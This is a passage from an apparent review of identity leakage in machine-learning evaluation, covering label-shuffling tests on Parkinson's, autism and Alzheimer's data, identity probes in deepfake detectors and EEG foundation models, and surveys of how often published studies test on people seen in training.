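Chaibub Neto and colleagues applied the test to mPower, a study in which people with and without Parkinson's disease recorded their voices and tapped on their phones at home. They chose 11 men with the disease and 11 healthy men, each with at least 100 recordings. They matched the groups by age so that a classifier could not use age as a substitute for disease. The classifier was a random forest that used either 13 voice features or 41 tapping features.

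With a record-wise split, the voice classifier had an AUC of 0.952. When the diagnoses were shuffled, the median AUC was 0.954. The classifier predicted the real diagnoses no better than the shuffled ones (p = 0.58), so its high AUC is no evidence that it detected Parkinson's disease. Chaibub Neto and colleagues repeated the analysis on 30 random splits of the records, and the p-value never fell below 0.05. The classifier also failed to detect the disease in new people (p = 0.72).

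On the tapping task, the classifier again did far better than chance on shuffled diagnoses, so identity leakage was present, but it predicted the real diagnoses significantly better (p = 0.014). With a subject-disjoint split, the evidence that it detected the disease was weaker (p = 0.055). The same test distinguished a classifier that showed no sign of detecting the disease from one that detected it but still had an inflated score.

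The researchers also found leakage in two public sets of Parkinson's voice recordings, one with 32 people and the other with 40. The first has only six or seven recordings per person, so leakage does not require hundreds of records from each.

The recordings in these tests capture a person's surroundings as well as their voice. Chaibub Neto and colleagues suggest that background noise and distance from the microphone may help identify people who always record in the same place. A subject-disjoint split also removes the benefit of these cues, unless they correlate with the diagnosis across people.

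### Larger groups and underfitting

Chaibub Neto and colleagues repeated the tests with larger groups, up to 240 people for voice and 290 for tapping. Scores on shuffled diagnoses fell as the groups grew, which fits the simulations, where individuals were harder to recognise in larger groups. But the researchers also lowered the minimum number of recordings per person from 100 to 10, so the classifier had fewer examples of each person to learn from. The experiment does not separate the effects of these two changes.

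Scores on the voice data remained high even when the diagnoses of 240 people were shuffled. With a record-wise split, scores on the real diagnoses began to exceed those on the shuffled ones only at that size. A classifier trained on 120 people with a subject-disjoint split still could not detect the disease in new people. The voice features may contain little information about Parkinson's disease, or the researchers may not have cleaned the recordings well enough to reveal it.

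For tapping, scores on new people improved greatly with more participants. This supports part of Little's argument, because the classifier trained on only 11 people had evidently missed patterns that could be learned from a larger group. Its subject-disjoint score underestimated how well a classifier can do with tapping data, although it may have been a fair estimate for one trained on 11 people.

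Underfitting and identity leakage therefore occurred in the same data. Chaibub Neto and colleagues conclude that underfitting alone cannot explain the gap, since it cannot account for the high scores on shuffled diagnoses. They do not estimate how much of the gap each cause explains. Adding people reduces underfitting, whereas a record-wise split only hides it and leaves the leakage in place.

### Autism from hand movements

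*Identifying the signature of prospective motor control in children with autism* (Cavallo, Romeo et al., 2021) found both effects in a study of how children reach for a bottle. Twenty autistic and 20 typically developing children, similar in age, height and IQ, picked up the bottle to put it in a box, pour from it or pass it to someone. Cameras tracked markers on the hand, and the researchers gave a classifier the speed, height and grip of 40 movements per child, 1,600 in all. They averaged its scores over each child's movements to give each child one diagnosis.

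With a record-wise split, a support vector machine classified every child correctly. It could also identify the individual children without error. On new children, it classified 30 out of 40 correctly (75%), significantly better than chance (p = 0.01).

The researchers then shuffled the diagnoses among the children. With a record-wise split, accuracy on the shuffled diagnoses was always above 50%, and in about one in six shuffles it was 100%, the same as on the real diagnoses (p = 0.17). With a subject-disjoint split, accuracy on the shuffled diagnoses was centred on 50%.

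The perfect record-wise score was therefore not evidence of a difference between the groups, although testing on new children did show one. No classifier can score above 100%, so any knowledge of autism could not have raised the record-wise score. A researcher who used only the record-wise split would have overestimated accuracy and lacked good evidence for an effect that seems to be real.

Accuracy on new children also increased with the number of children in training. It was at chance after training on four or ten children, 61% after 20, and 75% after 39, while the record-wise score was already perfect with four. Accuracy on new children was still rising at 39, so part of the 25-point gap between the two scores probably reflects the small number of children.

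As in age estimation, tuning a classifier on people already in its training data led to worse settings for new people. When Cavallo and colleagues chose the settings with a record-wise split, accuracy on new children was only 58%, not significantly above chance. When they used a subject-disjoint split instead, accuracy was 75%.

### Made-up attributes

Researchers can also test for leakage by inventing an attribute and giving each person a random value. This is a single run of the shuffling test, so it is practical for large neural networks that would take too long to retrain a thousand times.

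Yagis, Atnafu and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of data leakage in brain MRI classification*, gave 200 people a random diagnosis of "Alzheimer's disease" or "healthy". The data were brain scans, and the researchers used eight cross-sections, called slices, from each person's scan. They trained three image networks on the fake diagnoses and on the real ones:

| Diagnosis | Slices split at random | Split by person |
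|---|---|---|
| Real | 94.2% to 99.0% | 66.0% to 68.9% |
| Random | 93.7% to 95.9% | 49.3% to 53.4% |

Under the random split, the networks predicted randomly assigned diagnoses with about 95% accuracy. When the researchers held out whole people, that accuracy fell to chance, as it should. The real diagnosis remained predictable at 66% to 69%, so these scans contain a usable sign of Alzheimer's disease. The random split had almost completely hidden this difference between the real and random labels.

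The eight slices came from one scan, so a network could match them by the shape of the head, the scanner settings or anything else that stayed the same during the scan. A second scan of each person on another day would show how much of the 95% depends on the person's anatomy.

A made-up attribute does not always reveal leakage. Eid and colleagues also tested their privacy system for photographs, described earlier, on recordings of 2,618 speakers saying single words. They used a fixed formula to assign each speaker ID to one of ten groups. A speaker's group has nothing to do with how they sound, but a program that recognised the speaker could still learn the group.

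The recordings were split at random, so the same speaker could appear in both the training and test data. Even so, an attacker using the 128 numbers from an unprotected version of the system guessed the group with only 10.8% accuracy, while knowing only which word the person had said gave 12.7%. The attacker therefore gained nothing measurable from recognising speakers.

Eid and colleagues attribute the result to the groups' lack of acoustic meaning. That alone cannot explain it under a random split, since the fake diagnoses of Yagis and colleagues were also meaningless and a classifier still learned to predict them. The 128 numbers may contain too little about the person, as with the photographs. The attacker also had few examples of each speaker, about four recordings if the 10,000 in its training set were spread evenly.

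Eid and colleagues then replaced the random groups with groups of speakers whose recordings had similar average frequencies. A classifier working directly from the sound predicted these groups with 56.4% accuracy, compared with 25.1% for always choosing the largest group. The new groups are more useful for testing privacy because they relate to the voice, but they isolate identity leakage less well, since a classifier can predict them without recognising anyone.

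### Shuffling labels in tests on new people

Researchers can use the same shuffling with a subject-disjoint split to check for chance results instead of identity leakage. In *Beyond Participant-Level Cross-Validation*, Alve (2026) simulated studies of 20 to 80 people with 8 to 30 records each and no real effect. No person appeared in both the training and test sets. A significance test that treated every record as independent still gave false positives in 70% to 80% of the studies, compared with the intended rate of 5%. Shuffling the labels between people and repeating the whole analysis reduced the rate to between 2.5% and 10%.

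The repeated analysis has to include the choice of classifier. Alve also simulated researchers who tried eight methods and reported the best one. They found a false effect in 24% of the studies when they shuffled the labels only after choosing the best method, compared with 4% when they repeated the search for every shuffle. Each figure comes from at most 30 simulated studies, so the exact rates are uncertain. Reporting only the best method is one form of the problem that Saeb and colleagues conceded to Little, in which developers adapt their methods to the test data. Shuffling cannot correct for earlier choices that researchers made after seeing results but left out of the repeated analysis.

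The method also assumes that any person could equally well have had any of the labels if the features contained no information about the attribute. This assumption fails if most patients come from one hospital and most healthy people from another. A classifier could then score higher than it does with shuffled labels by recognising the hospital, without detecting the disease. Alve recommends shuffling only within known groups such as hospitals or families, which preserves the link between group and diagnosis. Chaibub Neto and colleagues matched their participants by age for a similar reason.

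### Why shuffling by person does not suit varying attributes

Shuffling diagnoses between people works because each person has one label. Someone who is sometimes calm and sometimes angry has no single label to pass to another person. Researchers can shuffle the labels of individual records instead, but the result means something different.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *What Causes Performance Degradation in Cross-Subject EEG Classification?*, tried both methods on the same EEG recordings. Fifty people, some with Parkinson's disease, listened to a series of sounds in which most were standard and a few were different. One network predicted whether the person had Parkinson's disease, a fixed attribute. Another predicted which type of sound the person had just heard, a varying one. The researchers shuffled the diagnoses between people and the sound labels between records. The table gives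 F1 scores, where about 50% is chance:

| What the network predicts | Split | Real labels | Shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parkinson's disease | record-wise | 98.35% | 98.15% |
| Parkinson's disease | subject-disjoint | 67.69% | 49.60% |
| Type of sound | record-wise | 65.25% | 49.77% |
| Type of sound | subject-disjoint | 64.35% | 48.92% |

Shuffling barely changed the score for Parkinson's disease under the record-wise split, much as with the phone recordings. It reduced the score for the type of sound to chance under both splits. Wang and colleagues conclude that identity cannot serve as a shortcut for an attribute that varies within a person.

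Their result shows only that recognising the person is not enough to know the label. A classifier may still use personal patterns, such as the pitch of Anna's voice when she is calm. Shuffling the labels of individual recordings destroys these patterns along with any general rule about anger, so the score would fall to chance even if the classifier relied entirely on personal patterns.

Familiarity probably added little in this experiment, because results for the type of sound differed by less than one point between the splits. Shuffling individual labels would not explain the much larger gaps for emotion in speech.

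Chaibub Neto and colleagues say that their test does not apply directly when one person's records have different labels. They suggest *restricted permutations*, which shuffle labels only in ways that preserve a chosen structure, but leave the details to future work. With two labels, one could swap them in all the records of a randomly chosen half of the people. Anna's calm recordings would all become "angry" and her angry ones "calm", while Ben's labels stayed the same. No general rule about anger would then work, but a classifier could still learn the pattern for each speaker. A record-wise score above chance would show that the classifier was using personal patterns or near-copies of the test recordings.

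## Searching for identity inside trained models

In the experiments so far, researchers inferred from a classifier's scores that it uses identity. They can also look for identity in a trained network's embeddings, and have done so most often in deepfake detection and EEG analysis. In both fields, finding identity has been easier than showing how it affects the predictions.

### What an identity probe can show

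An identity probe is a simple classifier, usually linear, that researchers train to identify the subject from a network's embeddings. They freeze the network first, so the probe can only use information already in the embeddings. A probe can only identify people in its training set, so its test records must come from those same people and can be near-copies of the training records. Lin and colleagues therefore cut each person's EEG into five consecutive blocks and test the probe on one block at a time, which keeps the neighbours of most test windows out of the training set. If a person has only one recording, the probe may still be recognising the session instead of the person.

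A probe's score on embeddings also needs to be compared with its score on the raw data, which may identify people too. In *DEFT*, Deng, Jiang and colleagues (2026) ran probes on raw EEG and on embeddings from pretrained encoders. The embeddings made the subject easier to identify but improved prediction of the task label only modestly.

A high score shows that the embeddings contain identity, but not that the classifier on top uses it. Suppose an embedding consists of two numbers, one that differs between people and one that differs between emotions. An identity probe would use the first number, while an emotion classifier could give it a weight of zero. Similarly, some of the depression networks in the previous section had embeddings that identified almost every speaker, but their classifiers only partly used that information.

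A low score does not prove that identity is absent, because a linear probe misses information stored nonlinearly. A score above chance may also be very weak evidence of identity when the attribute is fixed for each person. In a group of 50 women and 50 men, an embedding that contained only sex would double the chance of naming the right person, from 1% to 2%. To find out whether a classifier uses identity, researchers have to change or remove the identity information and see whether the predictions change.

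### Identity in deepfake detectors

A deepfake detector decides whether a picture of a face is real or manipulated, which is a property of the picture, not of the person. Even so, one of the best-known claims about identity inside a network concerns these detectors. A face-swapping program replaces the face in one picture with somebody else's, but the result keeps some features of the face it replaced, so it matches neither person exactly. In *Implicit Identity Leakage*, Dong, Wang and colleagues (2022) argue that a detector could learn which faces belong to real people and which are such blends, without learning to find traces of editing. They call this *implicit identity leakage*.

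Dong and colleagues trained their detectors on 720 original videos from FaceForensics++ and 3,600 fakes made by five programs. If each original has five fakes, a detector that only recognised the person in the original could do no better than label every video fake. Identity helps the detector only if the manipulation changes who the person appears to be, which is different from repeating a label stored for that person.

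Dong and colleagues trained deepfake detectors with five network designs, froze them, and trained linear probes to identify the people in the pictures. The probes worked to varying degrees on FaceForensics++ and on two datasets not used to train the detectors, the deepfake collection Celeb-DF and a face-recognition dataset. The researchers conclude that the detectors had learned identity by accident. However, they built the detectors from networks already trained on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs, and such networks may be able to tell faces apart before deepfake training. Running the same probes on the networks before that training would show how much of this ability it added.

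To measure the effect of identity on the predictions, Dong and colleagues divided each picture into a 16-by-16 grid of patches. They reasoned that a nose or a mouth alone does not show who someone is, but the combination does. Let f(N) be the detector's output for the whole picture, f(∅) its output when every patch is blank, and f({i}) its output when only patch i is visible. The joint effect of the patches is

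I = [f(N) − f(∅)] − Σ [f({i}) − f(∅)]

where the sum runs over all patches. It is the part of the output that remains after subtracting what each patch contributes alone. The researchers then used I in place of the detector's output and calculated how well it distinguished real pictures from fakes:

| Network | AUC of the joint effect, FaceForensics++ | AUC of the joint effect, Celeb-DF |
|---|---|---|
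| ResNet-18 | 0.815 | 0.469 |
| ResNet-34 | 0.898 | 0.472 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.996 | 0.495 |
| Xception | 0.973 | 0.472 |
| EfficientNet-b3 | 0.949 | 0.444 |

Dong and colleagues infer that identity helps on the dataset used for training and misleads the detector on another. The AUCs on Celeb-DF are all slightly below 0.5. However, the test included only 178 real videos, so chance could easily move an AUC by 0.02 or 0.03, and the five networks were tested on the same videos, so their results are not independent. Most of these results are better described as identity not helping the detector than as identity misleading it.

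### Does the joint effect measure identity?

The joint effect includes everything a detector can find only by comparing patches, not just identity. If a swapped face is slightly lighter than the neck, neither patch looks wrong by itself. A detector that responded only to this mismatch would have a large joint effect without using any information about who the person was. Identity can also be local, as with a distinctive mole, and the score would not capture it.

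The single-patch outputs are also a problem, because a picture with one visible patch and 255 blank ones is unlike anything in the training data. If the detector barely reacts to such pictures, the sum in the formula is close to zero and the joint effect nearly equals the full output. An AUC of 0.996 on FaceForensics++ might then mean only that the detector works on the kind of data it was trained on.

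Comparing the joint effect with complete detectors gives mixed results. A complete ResNet-34 detector had an AUC of 0.64 on Celeb-DF, well above the 0.47 for its joint effect, so something outside the joint effect may have carried over to the new dataset. The complete Xception detector scored only 0.49, about the same as its joint effect. These comparisons are rough because the complete detectors were scored on whole videos and the joint effect on single frames.

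Dong and colleagues also trained the detector to locate small altered areas, reasoning that a small area seldom shows who someone is. A probe recovered less identity information from the new detector, and its AUC on Celeb-DF rose from 0.64 to 0.91. But more than half of this gain came from ordinary changes to the training pictures, such as cropping, blurring and compression. Dong and colleagues suggest that these changes also disrupt identity, but the changes could just as well have made the detector more robust to differences in picture quality.

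### Later work on deepfakes

In *SELFI*, Kim, Jang and colleagues (2025) reached a different conclusion about whether identity is harmful. They froze a face-recognition network that had never been trained on deepfakes and trained a small classifier to detect fakes from its embeddings. The result depended on the program that made the fakes. The classifier worked fairly well for two face-swapping programs, and when it was trained on fakes from one, it kept much of its performance on fakes from the other. In one case, the AUC fell from 0.846 to 0.745. A classifier trained on fakes from a program called Face2Face had an AUC of 0.826 on other Face2Face fakes and 0.523 on fakes from one of the face-swapping programs.

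Kim and colleagues then added these embeddings to a detector that adjusts their weight for each picture. The average AUC on four other datasets rose from 0.807 to 0.846, although AUC fell slightly on one of them. This result is hard to reconcile with the view that identity always harms detection. But it does not show that identity itself helped, because face-recognition embeddings may also capture blur or other traces of manipulation.

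In *Low-rank Orthogonal Subspace Intervention for Generalizable Face Forgery Detection*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained a detector to discard 32 directions from the features in each of the last 12 layers of CLIP, a large pretrained image network. The AUC on Celeb-DF rose from 0.763 to 0.901. They describe the discarded part as identity and background, but training selected it using only the labels "real" and "fake", so the improvement does not show what the discarded part contained.

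Ahmadiadli, Zhang and Khan (2025), in *Beyond Identity*, apply the explanation of Dong and colleagues to fake speech and try to make a detector ignore the speaker. They replaced a band of frequencies or a stretch of time in fake recordings with the same part of a real recording by the same speaker. They first trained a network to tell these altered fakes from the originals, a task in which the voice was of little use because the speaker was the same in both. They then trained it to separate real speech from fake. It did better than their baseline on three other datasets, with F1 scores of 0.230, 0.604 and 0.813. The lowest score is still poor, and practice at finding splices could improve a detector even if it had not relied on voices before.

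Dao, Matrouf and Evans (2026), in *Assessing the Impact of Speaker Identity in Speech Spoofing Detection*, used adversarial training, as in the depression experiment, to make a detector's embeddings reveal less about who was speaking. Across four datasets, this lowered the average *equal error rate*, the error rate at the threshold where the miss and false-alarm rates are equal, by 17% relative to the baseline. For the hardest type of attack, the reduction was as much as 48%. This is better evidence that speaker information interferes with detecting fakes, because the training targeted the speaker directly rather than a feature presumed to stand for the speaker.

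### Stress in a classroom

In EEG research, the argument about identity concerns pretrained encoders like those described earlier, called *foundation models*. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *From Theory to Application*, fine-tuned one of them, LaBraM, to detect stress in 18 graduate students. The students filled in a questionnaire before each recording, then sat in a classroom with their eyes open for five minutes. The researchers used 82 recordings, 19 of which counted as elevated stress.

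They divided the recordings at random into training, validation and test sets, so the same student could appear in all three. They also shuffled the five-second windows within each set to keep the network from relying on their order in time, but shuffling doesn't hide the student's identity. Balanced accuracy was 90.5% on the best of four random splits, about 87% on two others, and 66.8% on the worst. Each test set contained only about two recordings with elevated stress. Misclassifying one of them would lower balanced accuracy by about 25 points, roughly the difference between the best and worst splits.

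Lin and colleagues tested LaBraM and two other foundation models, CBraMod and REVE, on 70 recordings from 17 students in the same dataset. When no student appeared in both the training and test sets, the three models had balanced accuracies between 43% and 50%, where chance is 50%. Five methods without pretraining scored between 48% and 55%. Tzyy-Ping Jung, whose laboratory supplied the data, is an author of both papers.

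The difference of 40 points or more does not come only from how the data were split. The 90.5% is the best of four results that average 83%. The two studies also used slightly different sets of recordings and different training settings, and Lin and colleagues scored whole recordings instead of windows. Identity leakage is still the most likely main cause, because most of these students were in the same stress class every time.

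### Four datasets and the share of identity

Lin and colleagues asked what a network has learned when it scores well on people it has never seen. They were less concerned with chance-level results, which leave little to explain. Before training any of the networks, they settled on four datasets that differ in whether the label changes within a person and whether earlier research had established an EEG sign of the label that different people share.

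| | Established EEG sign | No established EEG sign |
|---|---|---|
| **Label varies within a person** | Mental arithmetic or rest: 36 people, accuracy 69–76% | Sleep-deprived or rested: 36 people, accuracy 48–56% |
| **Label fixed, or nearly so** | Alzheimer's disease or healthy: 65 people, accuracy 75–81% | Elevated or normal stress: 17 people, accuracy 43–50% |

The accuracies are balanced accuracies on new people, and the ranges cover the three models with and without fine-tuning. The models did clearly better than chance only where there was an established sign. Each cell has only one dataset, so other differences between the datasets could also explain this.

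Lin and colleagues then measured how much of the variation in the embeddings lies between people. They computed the average embedding of each person s, written m_s, and the average m of all windows. With n_s windows from person s, the share is

Σ n_s ‖m_s − m‖² / Σ ‖x − m‖²

where the lower sum runs over the embedding x of every window. It would be 1 if all windows from a person were identical. Even random numbers give a share above zero, because averages of random numbers differ a little. For S people and N windows, the expected share is (S − 1)/(N − 1), or about 2% for the arithmetic data.

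The measured share was 27% to 30% for arithmetic and 46% to 59% for Alzheimer's disease. Across the four datasets and three models, it was 13 to 89 times the share for random numbers. These multiples are less striking than they sound, because windows from one recording have an electrode cap and a state of alertness in common, while random windows have nothing in common. The expected share for random numbers also shrinks as the recordings get longer.

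Fine-tuning raised the share linked to identity in all 12 combinations, by 10 to 63 points. The share linked to the label rose clearly only in the two datasets with an established sign, by 0.6 to 8.4 points. Lin and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning strengthens identity whether or not there is anything to learn about the label. Part of the increase in the identity share may simply come from cross-validation, which produces five fine-tuned networks and puts each person in the test set of only one. If the researchers pooled test embeddings from all five, as they did in a related analysis, differences between the networks would look like differences between people.

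They also traced some of the identity signal to the smooth background of the EEG spectrum, which falls as frequency rises. Removing this background lowered the accuracy of identity probes by 9 to 19 points for LaBraM and CBraMod, but hardly changed it for REVE. Removing the spectrum's peaks, which brain rhythms produce, made almost no difference for any of the three models.

### Erasing identity from the embeddings

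Lin and colleagues next used *linear erasure* to test whether removing identity made the label easier or harder to predict. This method finds the directions in which people's average embeddings differ and removes them. Afterwards everyone has the same average, and a linear probe can no longer identify anyone. On the arithmetic data, the linear probes' accuracy at identifying people fell to zero from between 71% and 99.5%. More flexible probes could still recover some of the identity, especially from REVE, where they identified the right person in 56% of windows from the sleep data.

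The label remains readable after this procedure if it varies within a person. Suppose Anna's embeddings average 10, with 11 during arithmetic and 9 at rest, and Ben's average 4, with 5 during arithmetic and 3 at rest. Once their averages are made equal, arithmetic is one unit above the shared average for each of them, so a single threshold works for both. On the arithmetic data, erasure raised balanced accuracy on new people by 12.0 points for LaBraM, 6.0 for CBraMod and 7.4 for REVE. It also helped all three models on three further datasets with an established sign, by 4 to 27 points. On two datasets without an established sign, it lowered accuracy in five of six cases.

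The gain shows that differences between people had obscured the difference between arithmetic and rest, just as differences in the pitch of people's voices can obscure anger. It is not evidence of identity leakage, because the classifier had not seen the test people before and so could not recognise them.

Part of the gain may come from information about the test people. The number of directions removed is one less than the number of people in the whole dataset, which suggests that the researchers included the test people when they calculated the directions. If so, the procedure used each test person's average EEG, though not their labels. Adjusting for each test speaker's average voice had a similar benefit in the emotion experiments. A classifier would have no such average for a complete stranger.

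For a fixed attribute, the same test has only one possible outcome. Any difference between the two groups is also a difference between individuals, so erasure removes it:

| | Patient 1 | Patient 2 | Healthy 1 | Healthy 2 | Difference between groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average before erasure | 9 | 7 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Average after erasure | 5.5 | 5.5 | 5.5 | 5.5 | 0 |

Erasure removes the difference of 5 whether it came from the disease or from an unrelated trait that the two patients happened to share. A fall in accuracy after erasure would therefore not show which of these the classifier had used. For this reason, Lin and colleagues do not report the change in accuracy for Alzheimer's disease and stress.

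### Personal traits that happen to track the label

Lin and colleagues argue that a classifier can score well on new people while still relying on stable personal traits that have no real connection with the label. Suppose the patients in a small study happen to have thicker skulls than the healthy volunteers, and that skull thickness affects the EEG. A classifier could learn to diagnose people by skull thickness, and it would also succeed with the people held out for testing, because they come from the same unbalanced sample.

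The classifier in this example has not memorised anyone, so a subject-disjoint split does not expose the problem. It relies on a trait that several people share, which can predict the attribute for new people in the same study but fail in the next one. Mascara in the iris images is a similar trait, except that it is associated with sex well beyond one dataset.

A trait can track the label by coincidence or because of how researchers recruited people. Coincidence matters less as a study grows. If each person's result were an independent coin toss, balanced accuracy would typically vary around 50% by about 6 points with 65 people and about 12 points with 17. Cross-validation scores vary somewhat more. Even so, coincidence doesn't easily explain the 75% to 81% for Alzheimer's disease. The shuffling test from the previous section would give a better estimate of how much scores vary by chance.

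Recruitment is harder to rule out because differences in age or medication, for example, will not go away when more people join the study. Lin and colleagues show that embeddings contain a lot of information about identity, which makes such a shortcut possible, but they do not show that any of their classifiers used it. On the stress data, where they found the largest increases in the share of identity, the classifiers did not succeed on new people, so there was no success for a shortcut to explain.

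Several kinds of evidence could separate a real sign of a disease from a trait that merely accompanies it in one group:

- **A new group of people.** A coincidence is unlikely to recur in patients and volunteers whom other researchers recruit elsewhere. A difference in age might recur, so the new groups would also need to be matched on the traits under suspicion.
- **Changes within a person.** Stress comes and goes, so researchers can record the same student in both states and check whether the prediction changes too. A stable trait such as skull thickness cannot produce that change.
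- **A known physical effect of the disease.** If the classifier depends on a sign that independent studies have already linked to the disease, its success is less likely to be an accident of the sample.

Lin and colleagues say that no recording protocol can separate a dementia diagnosis from identity, because the diagnosis does not change within a person, and that only outside physiological evidence can help. This is slightly too strong, because dementia develops during a person's life. Recordings from before the illness could show whether the supposed sign appeared with it, although collecting them would take years and the person would also age.

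Their own results are a partial test of whether the models use the known sign of Alzheimer's disease, a slower and weaker alpha rhythm at the back of the head. This rhythm is a peak in the EEG spectrum. Removing the peaks changed the accuracy of predicting the diagnosis by at most half a point in any of the three models. Removing the smooth background, which helps identify people, changed it by at most about three points, and accuracy rose in one model. The models may have predicted the diagnosis from something else, or removing the peaks may have left enough of the rhythm for them to use. The models' accuracy on new people is well above chance, but these tests do not establish that it comes from the accepted sign of the disease.

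## How often published studies test on people seen in training

Reviewers in several fields have counted how many published studies tested only on people who were not in the training data. In four of the six counts below, fewer than a third of the studies clearly did. Many papers don't say clearly how they split their data, so each count depends on how the reviewers treated unclear cases.

### Six counts

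Saeb and colleagues searched Google Scholar for papers from 2010 onwards with "wearable", "smartphone" or "accelerometer" in the title. The text also had to contain "cross-validation" and a clinical term such as "diagnosis". They screened the first 200 of 369 results and kept 62 papers that predicted a clinical outcome from several records per person.

The review classed a paper as subject-disjoint if it used a term such as "leave-one-subject-out" or stated that the test subjects were new. It classed a paper as record-wise if it described a random split of the whole dataset or had more folds than people, which requires splitting someone's records across folds. It left out papers that fitted neither description. Of the remaining 62 papers, 34 were subject-disjoint and 28 were record-wise.

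Brookshire and colleagues searched Google Scholar and followed up references to find studies that used deep learning to detect conditions such as depression, Parkinson's disease and seizures in EEG. They did not try to find every paper. Of 63 papers, 17 clearly kept the people in the training and test sets separate, 39 split the data by segment, three used both methods and four were unclear. They counted a paper as splitting by segment if it described cutting recordings into segments but did not mention people when explaining the split.

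For *Computer-assisted analysis of routine EEG to identify hidden biomarkers of epilepsy*, Lemoine, Neves Briard and colleagues (2023) screened 10,166 records from several databases and found 37 studies that diagnosed epilepsy from ordinary EEG recordings without relying on visible seizures or spikes. Eight studies kept each person's segments together when splitting the data. Ten of the other 29 had not checked their results on separate data at all, so not all 29 used a record-wise split. Three of the eight that kept people together still had another kind of leakage, because they used the test data when choosing their features.

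Paplhám and Franc checked every age-estimation paper published at two leading computer-vision conferences since 2013, plus eight influential papers from elsewhere. Of the papers that used the MORPH police photographs, only two (about 10%) had a subject-disjoint split, and sixteen used a random split. The rest divided the data in special ways, for example to balance ethnic groups, and some of these may also have kept people separate. The percentage is approximate because the categories for the 16 conference papers add up to 19.

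*The AHEPA EEG benchmark* (Miltiadous, Ntetska and colleagues, 2026) reviews 46 journal papers that used one public dataset to detect dementia. The dataset holds EEG recordings from 36 people with Alzheimer's disease, 23 with frontotemporal dementia and 29 healthy people. The reviewers started from every paper that cited the dataset's description and rated each study on seven criteria, including whether it tested only on people who were not in the training data. They marked 11 studies as failing this criterion, and their notes suggest that three more may have split their data by segment rather than by person.

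*Diagnostic Performance of Artificial Intelligence for Parkinson's Disease Detection* (Gorce and Jacquier-Bret, 2026) reviews 30 studies that used deep learning to detect Parkinson's disease from handwriting and drawing, drawn from a search of five databases in July 2026. Only four of the studies reported a subject-disjoint split.

| Field | Published | Papers | Subject-disjoint | Unclear papers |
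|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical predictions from phones and wearables | from 2010 | 62 | 34 (55%) | left out |
| Brain disorders from EEG, deep learning | from 2018 | 63 | 17 (27%) | mostly counted as record-wise |
| Epilepsy from routine EEG | 2001–2022 | 37 | 8 (22%) | not counted as subject-disjoint |
| Age from MORPH photographs | from 2013 | about 21 | 2 (about 10%) | rule not given |
| Dementia from one EEG dataset | 2023–2025 | 46 | 32 to 35 (70–76%) | judged case by case |
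| Parkinson's disease from handwriting | up to July 2026 | 30 | 4 (13%) | not counted as subject-disjoint |

### Why the counts cannot be averaged

How a review handles unclear papers can by itself change the result considerably. Saeb and colleagues excluded 25 papers after reading them in full, some because the split was unclear. If all 25 had been unclear and had been counted as record-wise, the subject-disjoint share would have been 39% instead of 55%. The 13% for handwriting is a minimum, because the other 26 studies did not say whether the same people appeared in training and testing, and some may have kept them separate.

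The searches also selected different kinds of study. Saeb and colleagues required the phrase "cross-validation", which excludes many papers that used a single test set. Seven of the 37 epilepsy studies used no machine learning, only a threshold on one measurement. Of the 30 that did, seven (23%) kept all of each person's data on the same side of the split between training and test data.

Testing on people seen in training does more harm in some fields than in others. In the list by Brookshire and colleagues, 5 of the 21 papers on seizures alone were subject-disjoint (24%), as were 12 of the 41 on conditions such as Alzheimer's disease and depression (29%). The shares are similar, but in their own experiments the gap between record-wise and subject-disjoint results was 47 points for Alzheimer's disease and 14 for seizures, which come and go within a person. They also counted papers that trained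 a separate model for each patient as record-wise. Saeb and colleagues excluded such papers, whose models are meant for use on the people they were trained on.

Kapoor and Narayanan's review gives a much larger figure, 294 papers in 17 fields. As *On the Evaluation Protocol of Gesture Recognition for UAV-based Rescue Operation* (2026) explains, this figure combines all eight types of leakage in their taxonomy, so it is not limited to studies with overlapping people.

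### Published accuracies for sex from irises

Kuehlkamp and colleagues listed earlier results for predicting sex from irises and noted whether the same people appeared in training and testing:

| Study | Images | Same people in both sets | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thomas and colleagues, 2007 | 57,137 | yes | 75% |
| Lagree and Bowyer, 2011 | 600 | no | 47.67% to 62.17% |
| Bansal and colleagues, 2012 | 300 | yes | 83.06% |
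| Tapia and colleagues, 2014 | 3,000 | yes | 96.67% |
| Fairhurst and colleagues, 2015 | 1,600 | no | 49.61% to 89.74% |
| Tapia and colleagues, 2016, earlier dataset | 3,000 | yes | 91% |
| Tapia and colleagues, 2016, Gender-from-Iris | 3,000 | no | 85.33% |

The two highest accuracies come from tests that included people seen in training. The study with by far the most images also tested on people seen in training, but its 75% accuracy is lower than the best results on new people.

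Part of the variation in accuracy comes from how much of the eye the images showed. Kuehlkamp and Bowyer (2018), in *Predicting Gender from Iris Texture May Be Harder Than It Seems*, tested one network on 30 subject-disjoint splits of a new dataset of 2,005 people. Its accuracy averaged 63.4% on the iris and 80.8% on the whole eye. They also note that one published "iris-only" result of about 89% came from images that included eyelids and lashes. An accuracy above 80% in this literature can therefore occur even when nobody appears in both the training and test sets.

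The iris papers also show how hard it is to classify studies from their text. Kuehlkamp and colleagues recorded overlap in the 2007 and 2012 studies, but Bobeldyk and Ross found it unclear in both papers whether the training and test sets shared people. The 2014 paper reported 3,000 images of 1,500 people, which suggests one image of each eye. Bobeldyk and Ross later discovered that the dataset contained far fewer people, and the paper's authors confirmed the error. A reviewer relying on the published description could easily have classed that study as subject-disjoint.

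### Do studies with overlapping people report higher scores?

Papers with a record-wise split reported lower errors on average. Saeb and colleagues found usable accuracies in 47 of the 62 papers they reviewed. The median error was 5.6% in the record-wise papers and 13.0% in the subject-disjoint ones, a statistically significant difference. Some of it may come from the tasks, because prediction targets and devices varied between papers. The two groups had similar numbers of citations, with medians of 9.0 for record-wise papers and 10.5 for the others, so record-wise papers apparently received no less attention from other researchers.

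A similar difference appears in speech, where the attribute varies within a person. According to *Emotion as a Distribution* (2026), studies of IEMOCAP, a widely used emotion dataset, report about 78% to 80% with random splits and 70% to 75% on new speakers. The comparison is rough because the first range is plain accuracy and the second is averaged over the emotions.

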